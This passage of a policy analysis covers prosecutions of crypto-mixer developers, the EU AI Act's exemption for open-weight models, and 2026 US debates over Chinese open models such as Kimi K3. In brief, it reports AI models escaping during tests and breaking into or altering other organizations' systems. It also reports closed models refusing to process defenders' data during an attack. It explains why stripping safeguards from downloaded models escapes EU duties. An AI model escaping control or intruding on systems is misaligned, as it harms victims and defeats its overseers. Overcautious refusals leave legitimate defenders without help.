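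Arad is right about how mixers work. A judge in Sterlingov's appeal made the same point about Bitcoin Fog, saying that every payment into it advanced the conspiracy by enlarging the pool. But the jury in that case had already found a laundering conspiracy, and Storm's jury could not agree that there was one. Without that finding, the argument would make every lawful customer evidence against the developer. It also conflicts with the tolerance explanation. A regulator who tolerates a tool because most of its users are harmless assumes those users make it safer, but in a mixer they make it more useful to criminals.

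The Samourai founders went to prison even though the traced share of criminal money was smaller in their case than in Storm's. It was at most about 12 percent by the government's own totals, compared with the 15 percent that Storm's lawyer conceded. These figures count only money that investigators managed to trace, so the true shares are probably higher. The obvious difference between the cases is that the Samourai founders had invited criminals to use their service.

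Storm's lawyers also rely on Cox Communications v. Sony Music, a 2026 Supreme Court decision that an internet provider was not responsible for customers who used its service to pirate music. In an April filing quoted by Crypto Valley Journal, prosecutors said the ruling bore "no resemblance" to Storm's case, because he had deployed and updated Tornado Cash himself and collected millions in fees while knowing that sanctioned hackers used it. Klein told the court that Storm earned nothing from the improved relayer network. Both statements can be true, because the founders also held TORN, the project's token, and could profit from it.

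### What the Justice Department says about developers

In April 2025, three months before Storm's trial, Deputy Attorney General Todd Blanche issued a memo titled "Ending Regulation by Prosecution". He wrote that the Justice Department "is not a digital assets regulator" and that prosecutors would stop charging regulatory violations in cryptocurrency cases, including unlicensed money transmitting. After the verdict, another senior official, Matthew Galeotti, said that writing code without ill intent is not a crime. He said the department would not authorize new prosecutions over truly decentralized software that only automates transactions between users.

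On March 9, 2026, federal prosecutors in Manhattan nevertheless told Failla that they wanted to retry Storm. Crypto Valley Journal calls this a direct contradiction, though on the wording alone it isn't quite one. Prosecutors charged Storm in 2023, so his case is not new, and they can say that moving money known to be criminal is more than a regulatory violation. They also deny that Tornado Cash only automated transactions between users. L33tz and Baydakova report that Blanche, as acting attorney general, told a Bitcoin conference in 2026 that coders had nothing to fear unless they were helping a user they knew was committing crimes. That exception leaves room for Storm's case, since it is more or less what prosecutors say he did.

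But the government could have settled for the conviction it had. Its decision to seek a retrial is hard to reconcile with the spirit of Galeotti's statement, particularly since the Treasury had lifted its sanctions on the same software a year earlier. Sixty-six organizations, including the exchange Coinbase, have asked the Trump administration to drop the case.

The policy statements support the interest explanation because they are part of the same shift in the industry's favor as the Treasury's retreat on mixers. They protect developers only while officials choose to follow them. A later administration could withdraw them, and the New York office has already worked around them.

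### The developer provision in the CLARITY Act

Congress could settle the question by writing the control test into law. On January 12, 2026, Republican Senator Cynthia Lummis and Democratic Senator Ron Wyden introduced the Blockchain Regulatory Certainty Act. Under the bill, developers and infrastructure providers who do not control users' funds would not be money transmitters merely for writing code or maintaining a network, according to Gibson Dunn's *Digital Assets Recent Updates January 2026* (2026).

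A similar protection appeared in the Senate Banking Committee's draft of the CLARITY Act, a broad cryptocurrency bill that the House passed 294 to 134 in July 2025. The draft protected developers who do not hold users' money, with an exception based on what the developer knows. L33tz and Baydakova write that this exception appeared to be tied to a specific intent to help a criminal move funds. Peter Van Valkenburgh of Coin Center warned that a developer who answered a support email from someone laundering money could lose the protection.

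A protection like this would have helped some defendants more than others. Sterlingov would have gained nothing, because his mixer held the coins. Rodriguez and Hill might have met the control test, but their invitations to criminals look like the conduct the exception targets. The wording matters most for Storm. He passes if the test is whether he controlled the money in the pools, but he may not if a court also considers the website and the relayers. Even if he passed, the laundering and sanctions counts would remain, because those crimes do not require the defendant to be a money transmitter. The protection would not have applied to Pertsev, who was prosecuted under Dutch law.

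Such a rule would deprive prosecutors of the one charge on which they have convicted a developer of unchangeable software at trial. Tornado Cash shows how a service could be built to fit the exemption, with a profitable business around pools that nobody controls. Prosecutors would also find an exception that requires proof of specific intent much harder to meet than the rule Arad argued for, under which a developer who knows of the crimes and carries on is guilty. Defenders of the exemption answer that Arad's rule leaves developers unsure what is legal, and a good example is his difficulty in telling Failla when Storm's crime began.

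The CLARITY Act failed in the Senate on September 15, 2026, by a vote of 49 to 50, so the existing statute, which does not define transmission, still governs Storm's motion.

### Have the prosecutions deterred anyone?

Prosecutors intended these cases as a warning. Nicolas Roos, the federal attorney who announced the Samourai sentences, said they sent "a clear message". There is less evidence about whom the cases have deterred.

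Authorities seized Samourai's domain and servers with help from Iceland, which removed the coordination that Whirlpool depended on. Arresting the developers of Tornado Cash did not disable it. Klein told the court in April 2026 that both the pools and the website were still running, and DL News has reported record volumes after wallets associated with one man, Richard Heart, put in $400 million. Deposits linked to one person are little evidence of what ordinary users are doing, and those users had stayed away at least until mid-2025.

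The evidence of how these prosecutions affect developers is only anecdote and prediction. André Omietanski, general counsel of the blockchain company Aztec Labs, told the same conference as de Boer that founders would avoid the Netherlands and the rest of the EU. The law firm Mayer Brown thought mixer development might slow slightly while Storm's case continued. Omietanski's company has an interest in the answer, and neither he nor Mayer Brown gave figures for projects closed or programmers lost. In a sign of defiance, supporters had raised $4.7 million for Storm's defense by the time of the verdict, and the Ethereum Foundation pledged another $500,000 for his appeal.

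Public code repositories should provide better evidence because they record who contributes and when. A researcher could compare the change in the number of contributors to privacy tools after Pertsev's arrest with the change for other blockchain software. However, the Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash in the same month, so this comparison could not easily separate fear of prison from fear of sanctions.

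Such a count would also miss developers who continue under false names. Investigators found Sterlingov partly because he had registered at an early Bitcoin exchange under his real name, and his lawyer, Tor Ekeland, told The Rage that the "weird sick lesson" of the case was not to put your name on anything. A developer who follows this advice is harder to prosecute, but also harder for theft victims to contact. The Dutch court held it against Pertsev that he had dismissed such victims.

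## The EU AI Act's exemption for open models

The Dutch court blamed Alexey Pertsev for publishing software that he could no longer control. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force on August 1, 2024, requires much less of people who publish an AI model's weights, although they cannot control the copies either. It exempts most open models from several duties. The exemption is narrower than its name suggests, though it looks like a deliberate choice to leave a fringe alone.

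### What open models escape

The relevant rules cover general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. The European Commission enforces these rules through its AI Office and explains how it interprets them in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). As a rough test, the Commission treats a model as general-purpose if it can generate language, or images or video from text, and its training used more than 10²³ floating-point operations (the basic steps of computer arithmetic). Training a model with about a billion parameters takes roughly that many operations, so the test covers even fairly small language models.

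The Act's duties apply to a model's provider, meaning whoever develops it and offers it in the EU under their own name, wherever they are based. The heaviest duties apply only to models with "systemic risk", roughly the most advanced ones.

| Duty | Closed model without systemic risk | Open model without systemic risk | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
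| Give documentation to companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for respecting EU copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and secure it against attack | No | No | Yes |

Open models keep the copyright and training-summary duties because publishing weights reveals little about the data behind them.

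The bottom row matters most for the conjecture. Below the level of systemic risk, these rules do not require providers to build safeguards into either open or closed models. The exemption excuses providers of open models from paperwork, and it does not apply to models with systemic risk. EU lawmakers therefore never exempted open models from safeguards that they required of comparable closed ones.

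The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 package of amendments, left the exemption in force. It postponed rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). The European Commission's *Article 53*, which shows the amended text as of July 27, 2026, still includes the exemption and its exception for models with systemic risk.

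### What counts as open

To qualify, a provider must publish the model's weights, its architecture and information on how to use it. The licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. A licence does not qualify if it limits use to research or requires extra permission once a product has a certain number of users. An open-weight model can therefore fall outside the exemption because of its licence, even though anyone who has the file can run it.

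To be exempt, the model must also be free of charge. The Commission does not consider a model free if users can get it only from the provider's own website and must watch advertisements there, or if the provider collects their personal data for any purpose besides security. The provider may still sell optional support.

Developers can keep some safety measures without losing the exemption. They may check who is downloading the model, provided they do not discriminate unfairly, and the licence may forbid uses that pose a significant risk to public safety. For example, a developer could ban using the model to develop weapons, though it cannot see whether someone running the model on their own computer complies.

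Providers decide for themselves whether they qualify for the exemption, and Cerqueira Da Costa (2026) argues in *Free, Open, and Untouchable?* that regulators cannot verify what they declare. He reports that 97 percent of Chinese open models have permissive licences but only 12 percent disclose basic training data, and treats this as a gap between the models and the legal definition of openness. However, the definition does not require providers to publish their training data, so a company that keeps its data secret can still qualify, although it must publish a summary of that data.

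### The limit at 10²⁵ operations

The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations in total, 100 times the rough threshold for a general-purpose model. Providers must estimate the total before the main training run, and their estimate may be off by up to 30 percent. They must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed 10²⁵ operations, which can be long before training ends. Early notice is useful for open models because the Commission can do little about the copies after publication.

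A provider whose model is over the limit can argue that the model is not among the most advanced. The provider must prove this, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. It cannot argue that safeguards have removed the risk. The Commission applies this restriction to all models, but it makes particular sense for open ones because their users can remove the safeguards.

The count leaves out some computing that makes a model more capable. In distillation, developers train a small model to imitate a larger one. They must count the operations used to generate private training examples, but not those used to train the larger model. Suppose a company uses 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train a large model that it does not release, then 10²⁴ to generate examples and 4 × 10²⁴ to train a small model on them. The small model's total is 5 × 10²⁴, half the limit, although training the large model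 took three times the limit. The Commission can still designate such a small model as having systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

The Commission expects the bar set by that comparison with the most advanced models to rise as AI improves. This benefits developers who release open models somewhat behind their best closed ones. But a model that can help someone attack a hospital's computers does not become safer when a better model appears. In the decision rule, H depends on what the fringe can do, while the law's test depends partly on how far the fringe lags behind the most advanced models.

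### When someone removes the safeguards

A person who modifies a model becomes the provider of a new one only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission's working test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing that trained the original. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate that figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ floating-point operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other. In its *General FAQ*, the Commission expects modifiers to become providers only "in exceptional circumstances".

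Someone who strips safeguards from a downloaded model will fall far below this threshold. For a model with 100 billion parameters that took 5 × 10²⁴ operations to train, the threshold is about 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations. By a standard approximation, further training takes about six operations per parameter per token (a fragment of a word), so training on 10 million tokens would take 6 × 10¹⁸. The threshold is roughly 280,000 times higher, and even the lowest fallback threshold is more than 5,000 times higher. Someone who leaves off a separate filter does not modify the model.

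A regulator could argue, with some force, that the computing test is only indicative and that removing refusals from a very capable model plainly changes its systemic risk. But the Act ties systemic risk to capabilities, and the Commission ignores safeguards when it classifies a model, so removing them arguably does not change the classification. The guidelines do not bind courts, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

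Even a modifier who passed the test would be covered only if they put the model on the market, which the Act defines as supplying it "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not they charge for it. Someone who keeps a stripped model at home does not supply it to anyone, and a hobbyist who uploads one may not be acting commercially.

The original developer therefore seems to be responsible for small modifications, if anyone is. The Commission holds those who make large modifications responsible because the original provider could not reasonably foresee the new risk. This implies that the provider should foresee smaller changes, and the removal of safeguards is among the most predictable. The developer of an open model with systemic risk should thus plan for it before release. For models without systemic risk, the rules for general-purpose models give neither the developer nor the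 person who removes the safeguards any duty to prevent harm.

Since December 2, 2026, a recent amendment to the Act has banned AI systems that generate non-consensual sexually explicit content or child sexual abuse material, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). A system is a model together with the software that makes it usable. The Act's separate exemption for open-source systems does not cover prohibited ones, according to the law firm Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024). A person who offers an image generator stripped of its safeguards could therefore break the law however little computing the modification took.

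### Why the EU made the exemption

Lawmakers gave two reasons for the exemption in recital 102 of the Act's preamble. The first is that open models can help research and innovation and bring "significant growth opportunities for the Union economy". The second is that these models are already transparent if their weights, architecture and usage information are public, which explains why the exemption covers documentation.

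Stability AI, which develops open models, made similar arguments while the Act was in draft. Its *Grassroots innovation in open models suggested amendments to the AI Act* argued that a large company with a compliance department might cope with the proposed duties, but independent researchers and everyday developers probably could not. It also warned of damage to AI safety and European competitiveness. The company had an obvious interest, and its lobbying does not show why lawmakers agreed.

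Neither recital 102 nor the Commission's guidelines justifies the exemption on the grounds that most people use supervised models. The exclusion of models with systemic risk comes closer to this kind of tolerance, because the Act defines that risk partly by a model's reach, and lawmakers were willing to ask less of models with less impact. But they applied the same threshold to closed models, so it does not depend on how many people use supervised models.

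Regulators' limited reach over released copies does not explain the exemption well, because lawmakers kept the full set of duties for the most capable open models, whose copies are just as hard to recall as those of other open models. The availability of substitutes does not explain it well either, because good closed models were already available in 2024 and the EU did not use them as a reason to restrict open ones.

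The EU's self-interest best explains the exemption, including why it covers foreign models and even spares their makers from appointing an EU representative. Europe uses more open models than it builds, so its main interest is access to them. That interest has grown since the Act passed. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic's Fable 5 offline, and European companies saw how quickly they could lose an American model. Huxiu's *欧盟的“有条件需要* (2026), an analysis on a Chinese business site, describes firms turning to Chinese open models for that reason and because they are cheaper. The Estonian company Floxy, for example, cut its costs by about 92 percent by moving to DeepSeek-V3. These events happened after the Act was written, so they help explain why the EU would keep the exemption but not why it created it.

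The same lawmakers treated privacy coins far more strictly. The ban on keeping them at exchanges, dated two weeks before the AI Act, has no threshold like the Act's 10²⁵ and covers even coins with optional privacy features. The AI Act's treatment of smaller models, by contrast, does not depend on whether users can switch off their safeguards. Lawmakers were most likely stricter on coins because they expected less benefit from them. They praised open models for research and growth, while the coin regulation's preamble focuses on transfers that are hard to trace. Neither law, however, regulates personal use at home.

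### Enforcement since August 2026

On August 2, 2026, the Commission gained the power to demand information, evaluate models, order providers to reduce risks or withdraw a model, and fine them up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff at the time, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

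The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). More than 30 providers received them. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that some questions concerned safety and others copyright and transparency, and that most recipients were not yet in informal contact with the office. Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026) reports that the recipients came from several regions, so some were probably developers of open models from outside the EU. The Commission has not published the list of recipients.

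Publicly visible enforcement concerns closed models. In October the Commission disclosed requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after their models had broken into other organizations' systems, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes a Euronews report. Legal experts dispute whether the Act applies to those incidents, partly because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models still in research and development before they reach the market. The answer matters for open models too, because the best time to stop a dangerous one is before anyone can download it.

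The Commission has not announced any step that targets an open-weight model by name. This is weak evidence of tolerance, because its enforcement powers are only four months old and providers of models released before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply. That grace period covers DeepSeek's R1, the Chinese open model that drew worldwide attention in January 2025.

Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said in September that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. For an open model, such an order could stop the developer from offering downloads but would not remove copies that others already have.

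### Files that have already been copied

*Why we have six months to regulate the AI*, published in June 2026 by the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank, accepts that the Act covers foreign providers and that its exemption does not extend to models with systemic risk. It mainly argues that the Act is weak against model files, which spread through mirrors and file-sharing networks that no EU representative controls. Its main example is DeepSeek, whose weights stayed available on Hugging Face despite investigations in 13 jurisdictions and Italy's ban on the app.

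CEPS thinks the EU has about six months between a dangerous ability appearing in a closed model and reaching an open one. It cites a leaderboard on which the best closed model led the best open one by only 3.3 percent. That leaderboard ranks models by which answers people prefer, so it measures hacking skill poorly. The DeepSeek example is also limited, because the actions in it began more than a year before the AI Office could enforce anything.

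Cerqueira Da Costa gives another reason to expect little from the new powers. A company that gives its model away loses no revenue if Europe shuts it out, so the EU cannot use access to its market as leverage. He points to Clearview AI, an American facial-recognition company that has refused to pay about €100 million in European data protection fines. Even leverage over a company may not keep its models out of Europe. Meta, which has a European business, withheld some Llama models from the EU, but people there could still download them through Ollama, a tool for running models on their own computers.

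The EU does sometimes have leverage, though. Alibaba gives away its Qwen models but sells cloud services to Siemens, which has built Qwen into its product-management software, so Alibaba has European business to lose. The Act can also apply to companies that use a model. If a foreign developer clearly rules out use in the EU and a company puts the model into a product there anyway, the European Commission treats that company as the provider. This gives the EU leverage over the supervised use of open models, but not over someone running a copy at home.

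To reach the file itself, CEPS wants the EU to impose obligations on platforms such as Hugging Face and GitHub. These would probably need new legislation, because the Commission's guidelines treat the developer who uploads a model as its provider, not the site that hosts it. CEPS's claim that the legal text "mostly already covers" the problem is therefore doubtful for platforms.

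## United States policy on open-weight models in 2026

Unlike the EU, the United States has no law exempting open models, and its policy has mostly been to leave them alone. In July 2024 the NTIA advised the government to gather evidence about open-weight models before restricting them. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 went further and encouraged American companies to publish weights, on the grounds that open models could become worldwide standards and that the United States should supply them. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel write in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that Washington now treats the most advanced open models as having "geostrategic value". That policy came under strain in July 2026, when a Chinese company released an open model that came close to the best American closed ones.

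### Kimi K3 and the accusation of copying

Officials had considered acting against Chinese open models a year earlier. According to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), the Commerce Department thought about adding several Chinese laboratories to its Entity List, a list of foreign organizations that nobody may supply with controlled American technology without a license. The department also circulated draft supply-chain rules aimed at Chinese open models. The White House considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. The National Security Agency and the White House's cyber office considered a public warning. Officials who worried about stifling innovation stopped all four efforts.

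Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and published its weights eleven days later. ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions* says that the model, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, quickly topped a public leaderboard and that shares in American AI companies fell. K3 was also cheaper than its American rivals. Within days Axios reported that the idea of a ban had revived, partly because some of its opponents, such as the adviser Sriram Krishnan, had left the White House.

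On July 21 OpenAI disclosed the break-in by its escaped models. The victim, Hugging Face, said it had used a Chinese open model to help contain the attack because leading American closed models could not distinguish defenders from attackers and refused to process the data. Supporters of open models repeated this all week. In the decision rule, this use counts toward V because it was lawful and models with safeguards could not substitute for the open model.

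The next day, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable, that is, training K3 on Fable's answers. He called the operation covert and industrial-scale, and alleged that Moonshot had used export-restricted Nvidia chips in Thailand. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the government would consider sanctioning Chinese firms, or adding them to the Entity List, if their copying amounted to theft.

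Moonshot had already denied copying and credited K3's gains to its own design. Several researchers told CNN that Fable 5 had not been public long enough before K3 was finished for copying on that scale. China's Ministry of Commerce, in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question about the United States*, rejected the accusation and said that companies in both countries distill models. The allegation about chips is easier to act on because export law already covers them, and the Commerce Department was investigating Moonshot's access. Existing law covers distillation less clearly. In *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), the law firm Mishcon de Reya says it thinks breach of contract is usually the strongest claim, but a contract binds only those who agreed to it.

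Kratsios separated the accusation from open models in general, writing that legitimate distillation "plays a vital role in this open innovation ecosystem", according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). The administration could therefore punish Chinese companies for theft without restricting the publication of weights.

### The industry letter and Anthropic's position

On July 22, nearly 200 startups asked President Trump not to cut off access to Chinese open models, arguing that a ban would raise their costs and entrench a few American providers. Suhail Doshi of the startup Particle predicted that hundreds of companies would "instantly die", according to CEPA's *AI Confusion*.

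Two days later Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, posted the industry letter. Microsoft's copy is titled *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The letter had 25 signatories at first and 77 by July 28. A later list has more than 250, including Amazon, which had not signed in July.

The signatories argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They asked for more computing power for startups and researchers, and for narrow legal remedies against unlawful distillation. Many signatories had money at stake. Nvidia sells chips used to run open models, and venture firms such as Andreessen Horowitz fund startups that cannot afford the best closed models.

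OpenAI and Google, which earn their money from closed models, signed the letter within days. Anthropic did not, which left it the only frontier laboratory that had not signed, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on July 27 in a company statement that called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and said Anthropic had never advocated a ban. He also argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about cyberattacks or biological weapons, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to commit such crimes. Critics made the same kind of argument against the Clipper Chip. In the decision rule, a ban on American businesses using Chinese models would have an e close to zero and would place a real burden on lawful users.

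Amodei also proposed that the United States keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, act against industrial-scale distillation, and require safety tests of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. The testing requirement would depend on a model's abilities, however few people used it, which is a different principle from tolerating a small fringe.

He disagreed with the signatories about defense. In biology, he wrote, an attacker might quickly turn widely available materials into a pandemic virus, while vaccines and other defenses would take years. The signatories had reasoned from software, where defenders can find and fix a flaw before anyone exploits it. Both could be right in their own field, so conclusions about software may not apply to biology.

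Critics doubted Amodei's motives. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, had written a week earlier that the leading closed laboratories wanted the government "to eliminate their open-source competition". An unnamed source told Axios that those laboratories or their allies brought the administration an idea for a ban every three to five months. According to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, the New York Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals. These reports do not necessarily contradict Amodei, since a company can seek measures against Chinese developers without seeking a ban on open weights. But such measures could also protect Anthropic's sales.

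Other critics objected to the proposals themselves. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, called it nonsense to describe distillation as theft and warned that restrictions would leave the world building on foreign tools. Mishcon de Reya considered testing by capability the right structure, but noted that a rich laboratory can afford it more easily than a small open-source team, and that laboratories should not set the thresholds alone. It also doubted that keeping weights closed provides more than a delay.

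Under Amodei's proposal, if an American closed model failed a test, the government could keep it off the market until the developer fixed it. But an American test would come too late if a Chinese laboratory had already published a model that would have failed. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global and that China would have to agree to it.

### The testing framework

In early June, Trump signed an order setting up voluntary government reviews of advanced models, with agencies getting access for up to 30 days before release. The order expressly did not authorize mandatory licensing. On August 4, officials showed AI companies how the reviews would work. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reported that the framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and that it includes a clause against interpreting it as a restriction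 on open models after release.

News reports differ on whether the exemption covers only US companies' models. The Wall Street Journal's *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) described it that way, while Axios mentioned no such limit. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) pointed out that the exclusion seems to leave out the Chinese models that worry Washington most. Whether the exemption is limited to US companies may matter little in practice, because companies join the reviews to stay on good terms with the US government, and Moonshot has little reason to do that. Joseph Hoefer, who works on AI for the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese models (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). The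 absence of Chinese models is therefore weak evidence that officials were content to leave them alone.

The exemption matters more for American models. Meta disclosed on August 5 that its closed model Muse Spark 1.1 had reached the internet during a test and altered another company's systems. MacCarthy notes that Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version. He argues that publishing should not let Meta skip the review, because publication makes any fault harder to correct. A developer close to the frontier could also avoid review by opening its model, although it would give up the income from keeping it closed.

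Closed-model companies have a strong reason to join the nominally voluntary review scheme, because the government has shown that it can restrict access to their models if they refuse. On June 12 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license before any foreign person could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone until the department eased the order. Lawfare describes this as the first American export control on a model itself. The threat of such an order would matter much less to the developer of an open model that people have already downloaded.

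The June order may also have helped the fringe. A day later, the Chinese laboratory Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open model that it advertised as available across borders and on any company's own hardware. Z.ai almost certainly began developing the model before the order, but the order gave it a good sales argument.

### What became of the sanctions threat

By August the administration had backed away from sanctions for the time being. According to The Decoder, the New York Times reported that White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles, Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had spent weeks debating options including sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers. After protests from Silicon Valley, the administration turned to making American open models more competitive.

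Relations with China were probably another reason. Xi Jinping was due to visit in September, and industry officials expected no hard measures before then. Analysts quoted in CTV News' *As AI grows more powerful, a U.S.-China feud threatens safety efforts* feared that sanctions would wreck plans for talks on AI safety. The two governments did announce an AI dialogue in September, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

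The administration had previously declined to add the Chinese developer DeepSeek and more than 100 other firms to the Entity List because it feared escalating tensions with Beijing. A committee of several agencies had judged DeepSeek a security risk and approved the listings in 2025. Creative Collaboration's *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (2026) relays this from a Reuters report.

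### Why officials exempted open models

The administration has not published its reasons for the exemption. The framework was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Evidence of the administration's reasons therefore comes from officials' remarks on open models generally, from people who attended the meetings, and from the order of events.

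Officials mostly talked about innovation. Ramkumar presented the exemption as part of an effort to make AI safe without slowing innovation, and worry about slowing innovation had also stopped the four proposals in 2025. None of the officials quoted on the subject argued that open models are safe to leave alone because most people use models with safeguards. On July 23 the American and British governments' AI testing institutes published a joint evaluation that rated K3's hacking abilities significantly below those of other frontier models. Officials could have cited it to show that the fringe was still weak. The retreat from sanctions would fit that reasoning, but the reports attribute the retreat to industry protests.

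Competition with China explains part of the policy. The Action Plan aims to spread American models, which is a good reason to spare American developers a review, and adding to their burden would have been awkward just as a Chinese company took the lead in open models. But rivalry alone would also have been a reason to sanction Moonshot, and the administration put sanctions aside. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that officials seemed "more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly" than of Chinese competition. Officials also had a domestic reason to go slowly, since many American startups use Chinese models.

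MacCarthy also credits the exemption partly to lobbying by Nvidia and the startups, and Mitchell reports that Huang met Bessent, Lutnick and Trump the week before officials presented the framework. Huang may not have changed anyone's mind, since the administration had already favored open models for a year. The evidence supports the interest explanation if that interest includes cheap models for American businesses and domestic competition as well as advantage over China. The tolerance explanation has little support beyond the timing.

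### Which legal tools could reach published weights

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after a model's weights are published, but only at the right chokepoints. The same is true of the other tools officials considered.

| Tool | What it could reach | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions on a developer | Payments to the company and agreements with it | Copies that people can run without dealing with the company |
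| Entity List | Supplies of controlled American technology to the company | Americans who download its models |
| Export controls on weights | Unpublished weights and, since June 2026, access to a hosted model | Published weights |
| Procurement ban | Federal agencies and their contractors | Private buyers with no government business |
| Rules for hosts and cloud companies | Downloads and rented servers under American law | Private hardware and hosts abroad |

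Sanctions would restrict Americans' transactions with Moonshot. Its license for K3 lets anyone download, run and modify the model, but companies that earn large sums by selling access to it need a separate agreement with Moonshot. Sanctions could stop an American cloud company from signing one, while a programmer with a copy on a private server needs nothing further from Moonshot. The emergency-powers law behind many sanctions also exempts "informational materials", and Moonshot's defenders could argue that the exemption covers published weights.

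ComplexDiscovery describes the Entity List as a control on exports to the listed company. This is closer to how the list works than Axios's report that a designation would effectively cut off American access to a laboratory's models without a license. An American who downloads K3 sends nothing to Moonshot by doing so. Designating Moonshot would directly affect its supply of chips and other American technology, and so its next model. Cautious companies might also drop a listed developer's models, just as exchanges dropped Monero in countries that had not banned it.

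The January 2025 export controls covered only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and excluded published weights. Gomes notes that weights count as published once the public can get them and share them without restriction. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* says published weights were excluded because they cannot be contained, and adds that the Commerce Department does not enforce the controls. According to Harvard Law Review, the June order to Anthropic was instead an "is informed" letter, in which the department tells a particular company that it needs a license. The order worked because Anthropic ran the models on servers it controlled.

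The department might try to send such a letter to an American developer about to publish weights. That would be the last point at which an order could contain the model, but the developer could argue that the government was licensing speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech and recommends building constitutional protections into any licensing system either way. An American letter would do little to stop a Chinese company from publishing its own model from China.

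Chips are therefore the most practical target for controlling foreign models. Amodei and Mishcon de Reya disagree about much else, but both think governments can control computing hardware, because chips are scarce and physical while software costs almost nothing to copy. Chip controls can slow the training of future models but cannot affect K3, and Kratsios's allegation about Thailand suggests that Moonshot may have found a way around them.

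Procurement rules can also affect companies that supply government contractors. In a July 29 letter, Senator Cotton's office raised the case of Cursor, which makes coding tools. One of Cursor's agents uses the Chinese model Kimi, and large defense contractors use Cursor to write software for the Pentagon. A ban on Chinese models in defense work would make contractors ask their suppliers which models they use, and some suppliers might drop Chinese models for all their customers. One source told Axios that procurement rules, threats of listing and public pressure were already a slower and more durable substitute for a ban. Regulators similarly pressed exchanges to drop privacy coins. Both approaches work on companies that want to stay on good terms with the government but have little effect on people who don't.

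Sanctions on Moonshot would probably affect businesses much as the Tornado Cash sanctions did, with large companies withdrawing first and ordinary users following because access had become inconvenient. They would do even less to stop determined users than the Tornado Cash sanctions did. A mixer needs a public ledger for every payment and offers less privacy as other users leave, whereas someone with K3 on their own hardware needs no third party and can use it just as well if everyone else stops. Sanctions could hurt the developer more, because Moonshot has income, suppliers and future models to lose, while the Tornado Cash pools had no operator. Moonshot also owns its model, so the Fifth Circuit's reasoning that nobody can own the pools would be a poor defense.

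### China's draft export controls

Unlike the American government, the Chinese government can regulate Moonshot before the company publishes a model. On October 16, 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not using them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt, and other open-source exports would get simplified licensing. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse.

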